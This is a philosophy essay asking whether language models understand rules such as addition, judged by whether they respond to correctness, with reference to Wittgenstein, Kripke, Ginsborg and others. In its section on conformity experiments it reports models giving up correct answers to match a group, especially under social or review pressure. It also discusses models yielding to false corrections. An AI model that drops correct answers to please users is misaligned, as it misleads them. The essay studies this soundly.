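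Barman and colleagues draw a related contrast when discussing Kripke's answer to the sceptic, which appeals to a community's practice of correcting its members. They argue that other people continually hold a speaker to a rule, while a model in a test is held only to a fixed record of past judgements. They are right about tests, but users can correct a model in conversation. Suppose a model calls a horse a dog, a user objects, and the model changes its answer and gets the next horse right. Its parameters haven't changed, but the objection is now part of its input. Apart from not being face to face, this exchange fits Satne's definition much better than training does. The change usually ends with the conversation, unless software stores it for later.

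Training may have given the model this openness to correction, but that doesn't make it less real, since children also get better at taking correction with practice. A stronger objection is that the model may only be continuing a familiar pattern of complaint, apology and new answer. If so, it should give up right answers as readily as wrong ones. Researchers could test this by objecting equally often to both. A model that gave in every time would be responding to the user rather than to the standard, as the toddler does when her father wrongly tells her that a fox is a dog. Gemma 3 27B kept nearly all its right answers when researchers asked it to check them, but a neutral request puts less pressure on a model than an objection.

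A researcher could also run a version of the test with two sorting games in conversation. Suppose she teaches a model ordinary addition and addition without carrying, and gets it to answer 28 for 19 and 19 before saying which operation counts. The model should keep its answer if she then names addition without carrying, and withdraw it if she names ordinary addition. A strong model would probably do this in its written replies. A more informative test would check whether an internal signal like the one Kumaran and colleagues found changes with the rule before the model writes anything, and whether disrupting that signal stops the correction.

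## Does understanding require responding to correctness?

A language model that withdrew 28 as the sum of 19 and 19, but kept it as the answer for addition without carrying, would be responding to correctness. Whether it would also understand addition is a further question. Some philosophers think understanding a word or a rule requires being able to treat one's own uses of it as right or wrong. Others think understanding is a reliable and flexible ability, and that the world or other people can supply the standard of correctness.

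### "Now I can go on"

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines one person writing the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a pupil tries to find the law of the series. Suddenly the pupil says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1 and found that it fitted, or noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that the series was easy and continued it.

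Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding, since the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. He suggests that the pupil's words are more like a signal than a description of the pupil's state of mind. On this view, we judge whether the pupil used the signal rightly by what he does next, so if he writes 41, he probably did.

Understanding the series involves being able to continue it correctly, but a printer loaded with the formula would also produce 41. Understanding requires a response to correctness only if we add that the pupil can find out he was wrong. If he writes 40 and sees that it doesn't fit, he can take back what he said and admit that he only thought he could go on. The printer made no claim that it could take back. On this view, a use is only output unless the user could treat it as right or wrong.

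Ginsborg gives a more general argument in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*. "Slab" can't mean slab in the language of a builder's assistant unless he understands it that way, whereas water was H2O long before anyone recognised it as either. If the word's meaning were just his disposition to use it, the disposition would have to explain both why the word has that meaning and how he grasps it. It is hard to see how merely having a disposition could enable him to recognise what it amounts to. A dispositionalist can reply that grasping a meaning is just being able to use the word, a view that Ginsborg finds suggested in Paul Horwich's work. She prefers to add to the disposition the assistant's sense that his uses of the word fit.

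Ginsborg thinks many philosophers overlook this sense of fit because they describe language from outside. An English speaker can report that Germans use "glücklich" to mean happy, and that they apply it correctly to happy people, without having any attitude to the German word herself. From that position, correctness looks like one more fact about how Germans talk. Ginsborg argues that the "ought" that matters for meaning appears only from the point of view of someone using her own words. Anyone who studies a parrot or a language model is in the outsider's position, which is one reason it is hard to tell whether the parrot or the model understands.

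### A table and a formula

Treating understanding as an ability is attractive because it fits how we usually test for understanding. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions can set problems unlike the ones in the book. If the pupil solves them, she doesn't usually ask whether his answers also seemed fitting to him.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system can do, from model-based accounts, on which it consists in what the system has inside. They compare two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION multiplies half the acceleration due to gravity by the square of the time, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76% right.

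LOOK-UP has the better score, but it fails when asked about a time that isn't in its table. EQUATION can therefore rank higher on an ability-based account because it handles new cases. It can also rank higher on a model-based account because it represents how distance depends on time. Neither reason depends on a system's attitude to its own answers.

These accounts explain what is wrong with a table, but EQUATION could still be just a good instrument. For a feather, it predicts a fall of about 20 metres in two seconds. If the feather falls only two metres, nothing in EQUATION changes, whereas a physicist who had used the same formula would realise that she had left something out. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, connects the study of chatbots with that of how we gain knowledge from scientific instruments. We can learn a great deal from a thermometer without supposing that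 it understands heat.

Someone who treats understanding as an ability could answer that the physicist simply has more abilities, such as noticing a failed prediction, explaining it and choosing a better formula. That is a good answer, but it makes detecting and correcting errors part of what separates her from an instrument. The two sides would then agree that understanding a rule involves responding to correctness, and disagree only about whether this takes anything more than the right abilities. Someone who holds the ability view could instead say that understanding comes in degrees and that EQUATION has a little, but then a thermometer might have a little too.

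### The parrot, the child and the model

The accounts of correctness differ on the trained parrot, the child who counts by twos, and a language model that answers 171 for 57 + 124 and changes its answer to 181 when a user asks it to check.

| Account | Parrot that says "green" | Child who says 42 after 40 | Model that changes 171 to 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren (dispositions) | Means green, if its use is general and stable | Is counting by twos, if she reliably goes on that way | Means addition, if its errors die out as it rechecks |
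| Millikan (functions) | Has a learned purpose, perhaps only to get seeds | Has a purpose that comes from training and inherited ways of learning | Unclear, because its functions come from design and training |
| Davidson (interpretation) | Has no thoughts | Can understand, if she talks with others and has the idea of a mistake | Doubtful, if it has only text and shares no perceived objects with the user |
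| Dennett (interpretation) | Expects a seed for saying "green" | Knows how to count by twos | Is trying to add, if that predicts what it does |
| Ginsborg (sense of fit) | Reacts without understanding | Understands how to go on | Depends on whether it takes 181 to fit |
| Satne (correction) | Responds to seeds, not to disapproval | Has a concept, if she adjusts to correction | Comes close, if it also adjusts when users object |

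All of these accounts can credit the child with understanding, though for different reasons. The parrot is a problem mainly for a dispositionalist who looks at one word at a time. A holistic dispositionalist can point out that the parrot doesn't treat green things as coloured, or ask for the green cup when it wants that cup. The model does much better on this test, since it can use "sum" in a bill, a proof or a joke.

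But the child also resists when someone suggests 43. The model's withdrawal of 171 would be better evidence of understanding if the model also kept 181 when someone suggested a different answer.

Experiments on conformity bear on whether a system responds to correctness. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing others give it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a similar experiment that Zhu and others ran on language models. The prompt listed other participants' answers before asking for the model's own, and the researchers used only questions that the model could answer correctly by itself. Training to follow instructions made Gemma-2 and Llama-3 much less likely to go along with the group, while Mistral and Qwen2 had conformed little even before that training. Models conform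 more when the prompt describes the ballot as named rather than secret, or the vote as counting in a performance review.

A model that changes its answer because its name is on the ballot is responding to approval rather than to the question. It may still understand the question, since Asch's volunteers sometimes gave the group's wrong answer even though they could see which line was longer. But the model doesn't have the same things to lose as a person, who may have to face her colleagues the day after disagreeing with them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* calls the model's stake "emulated" and proposes testing models in groups whose members can really reward or punish disagreement.

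### Responding to a norm and owning it

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that language models respond to norms without owning them. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a user corrects it, and it apologises and says Canberra. It has adjusted to a norm, as it also does when it clears up a misunderstanding or changes its tone. Leighton thinks this is enough for models to take part in language. To own a norm, however, a speaker must recognise her claims as commitments, admit that a mistake was hers, understand the role of the reasons she gives, and be answerable for what she said, and Leighton holds that models meet none of these conditions.

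After admitting the mistake, the model may say Sydney again in a new conversation, which is some evidence that it doesn't respond to correctness. But a person with severe amnesia could also repeat a mistake that she had sincerely admitted an hour before. It also matters what we count as the speaker. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are best understood as talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the model in the abstract. If so, a new conversation brings a new speaker, and the old one may have kept to its correction for as long as it lasted.

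Leighton also considers models that write out their reasoning. A model may argue in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, and nothing pushes it to reconcile the two. A person shown her own earlier argument would have to explain what had changed. But the comparison is uneven, because the person has both arguments in front of her. A fairer test would show the model both transcripts and see whether it defended one of them, found a relevant difference between the cases, or sided with whichever came last. Leighton would reply that retrieving an old statement is different from treating it as one's own, but it isn't clear what a model would have to do to show that it treats a statement as its own.

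Even if Leighton is right about ownership, understanding may not require it. The child who insists on 42 seems to understand how to go on, even though she can't give reasons for her answer and nobody holds her responsible for it as they would an accountant.

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, asks for something between the two. A system that captions photographs conforms to a norm when it produces "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers. When a person says the same thing, a friend who thinks the animal is a leopard can challenge her, and she can answer that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. She can also dispute the norm itself. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes, and it chose vegetable, although botanists classify tomatoes as fruit. Schlangen argues that language depends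 on taking part in norms in this way, and that matching even nearly all the right answers would not be enough.

This requirement is easier to test than ownership. Schlangen wrote that a system would move towards meaningful language if it kept to a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections. The GPT-3 model of 2022 could not identify which of two objects in front of the screen was green, because it had access only to text. Many later models accept images, and they can defend a label or revise it when a user objects. By this test they have made progress, though Schlangen also holds that the organisation running a system must answer for its claims, because the system can't suffer the consequences.

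### Is understanding a status?

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that understanding is a status someone has within a rule-governed practice, where people challenge each other's claims and hold each other to them, so it is a mistake to look for it inside the model. On this view, when a person talks to a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness and bears responsibility. The model's words count as a claim or a reason only if people treat them as one. More capable models don't change this, and Fenoglio writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", meaning a test of someone's position in a practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

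The argument relies on Kripke's conclusion that no fact about an isolated individual settles what counts as going on correctly. But if Kripke is right, this applies to Jones as much as to a model, so it can't by itself explain why Jones has the status and the model lacks it. Presumably we treat Jones as someone who understands addition because of what she can do. Similarly, only an authority can grant a driving licence, but it grants them to people who have shown that they can drive, and a person can drive well without one. Fenoglio may be right that being answerable for a claim is like having a licence, but understanding the claim seems more like being able to drive.

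According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Reto Gubelmann takes the opposite view, that training on human feedback brings models into some of our practices and so gives their words meaning. The paper replies that people use models in their practices, but that this doesn't make the models participants. However, someone can be used in a practice and also take part in it, as an interpreter hired for a meeting does. The reply therefore depends on the paper's further claim that participants must be conscious agents.

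Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes 181 has not corrected a claim, because it never made one. Leighton objects that a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" can't be expected to have the complicated intentions Paul Grice described, in which a speaker intends her audience to recognise what she intends. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could require simpler intentions, but then whether models have them depends largely on whether models have beliefs and goals.

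### Explaining a model by its beliefs

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald explain that, for an interpretationist, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well enough. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use. Saying that an apple wants to fall is easy, but it predicts nothing unless we can tell when the apple wants to fall without watching whether it falls.

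Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu teaches students and reads French. In principle, we could explain this by the model's training and its billions of internal numbers, but nobody could use that explanation to predict the next answer. It is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a history professor. But for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, stored responses explain what it says, including its mistakes, better than any beliefs would.

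This approach can also explain some invented answers. If a model states without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we might predict that it will also say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If it does, then on this view it has a false belief and has made a mistake. Lederman and Mahowald say interpretationists would deny that the model had any beliefs if it contradicted itself about everything. They present these as the conclusions interpretationists should draw, and acknowledge that many philosophers reject interpretationism.

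Dispositionalists may reach the same verdict. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and act on what they have stored. One such agent began organising a Valentine's Day party. The paper points out that interpretationism and a narrow form of dispositionalism differ mostly in emphasis here, since both are based on the agent's dispositions to act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about chatbots. They find good evidence that models represent the world, but no conclusive evidence that the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

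Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can simply observe that ChatGPT understands questions. For example, if it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user replies that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges its mistake. From observations like these they infer that it knows what words mean, and so has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. They offer this as an argument from evidence, not as a theory of what minds consist of. ChatGPT might behave this way without understanding, but they think that possibility hardly weakens their argument, just as the possibility that someone standing over a corpse with a knife is innocent hardly weakens the case against him. They also reject the reply that the model is just predicting text. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* that, and they think the same is true of a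 model that predicts text.

Their reply to the sceptic is good, but the observation about Evans assumes too much. The apology alone doesn't show whether the model would have given in just as readily to a user who wrongly named Peter Strawson. We are usually right to say that people acknowledge their mistakes, because we have often seen them refuse false corrections. Seeing a model refuse them could support saying the same of it.

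Even if models have beliefs, some philosophers think understanding requires more. The interpretationist argument may show that models can be mistaken, as Malcolm's dog is on Dennett's view, without showing that they can respond to their mistakes.

### Does finding something fitting have to feel like anything?

Ginsborg says that a child sorting green beads has an "at least potential" awareness that each one belongs in the box. The qualification is sensible because an adult who adds up a bill while listening to the radio may not notice that each figure fits, but could say so if asked. It is unclear whether this awareness has to include conscious experience, so that finding a bead fitting feels like something.

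A conscious feeling would not be enough for understanding. Ginsborg allows that a hypnotised assistant might consciously feel compelled to say "Slab" and still not understand the word. Wittgenstein's pupil might feel sure that he can go on and then get stuck. Chen and colleagues also note that people's sense of understanding is an unreliable guide to whether they understand.

Experience might still be necessary, at least for some subjects. Chen and colleagues quote an example in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The daughter can define the word but hasn't had the experience. They suggest such experiences may cause understanding without being part of it. That seems right about a widow who no longer feels love but remembers it well. It is harder to think of an experience someone would need in order to understand addition.

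If the sense of fit has to be conscious, behavioural tests can't settle whether a model has it. The model might keep its right answers under pressure, withdraw its wrong ones and change its assessment when the rule changed, and someone could still say that none of this felt like anything to it. One could say the same about another person, but she has a body and brain like ours, and she smiled and winced before she had words for feelings. A model learned to write from people's descriptions of their experiences, so its descriptions of its own are much weaker evidence than hers.

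Ginsborg could say instead that finding something fitting consists in being ready to defend it, to resist alternatives and to correct slips. Researchers could test for these dispositions, but she doubts that adding more dispositions could turn a reaction into understanding. She could also treat the attitude as basic, neither an experience nor a set of dispositions. She would then need to explain how we can tell that the child has it and the parrot doesn't.

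Understanding is also separate from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn baby can be in pain without understanding any words, and even a conscious sense that 42 comes next need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that language models are sentient, but they think the interpretationist case for beliefs doesn't depend on sentience.

Whether a system understands is a separate question from whether it has moral status, which means counting morally for its own sake. Many philosophers connect moral status with the ability to suffer or with having interests. A model could understand the word "pain" well enough to correct a doctor's misuse of it, but this would not show that it could be in pain. Newborns matter morally even though they would fail every test of understanding, so failing those tests would not show that a creature lacks moral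 status.
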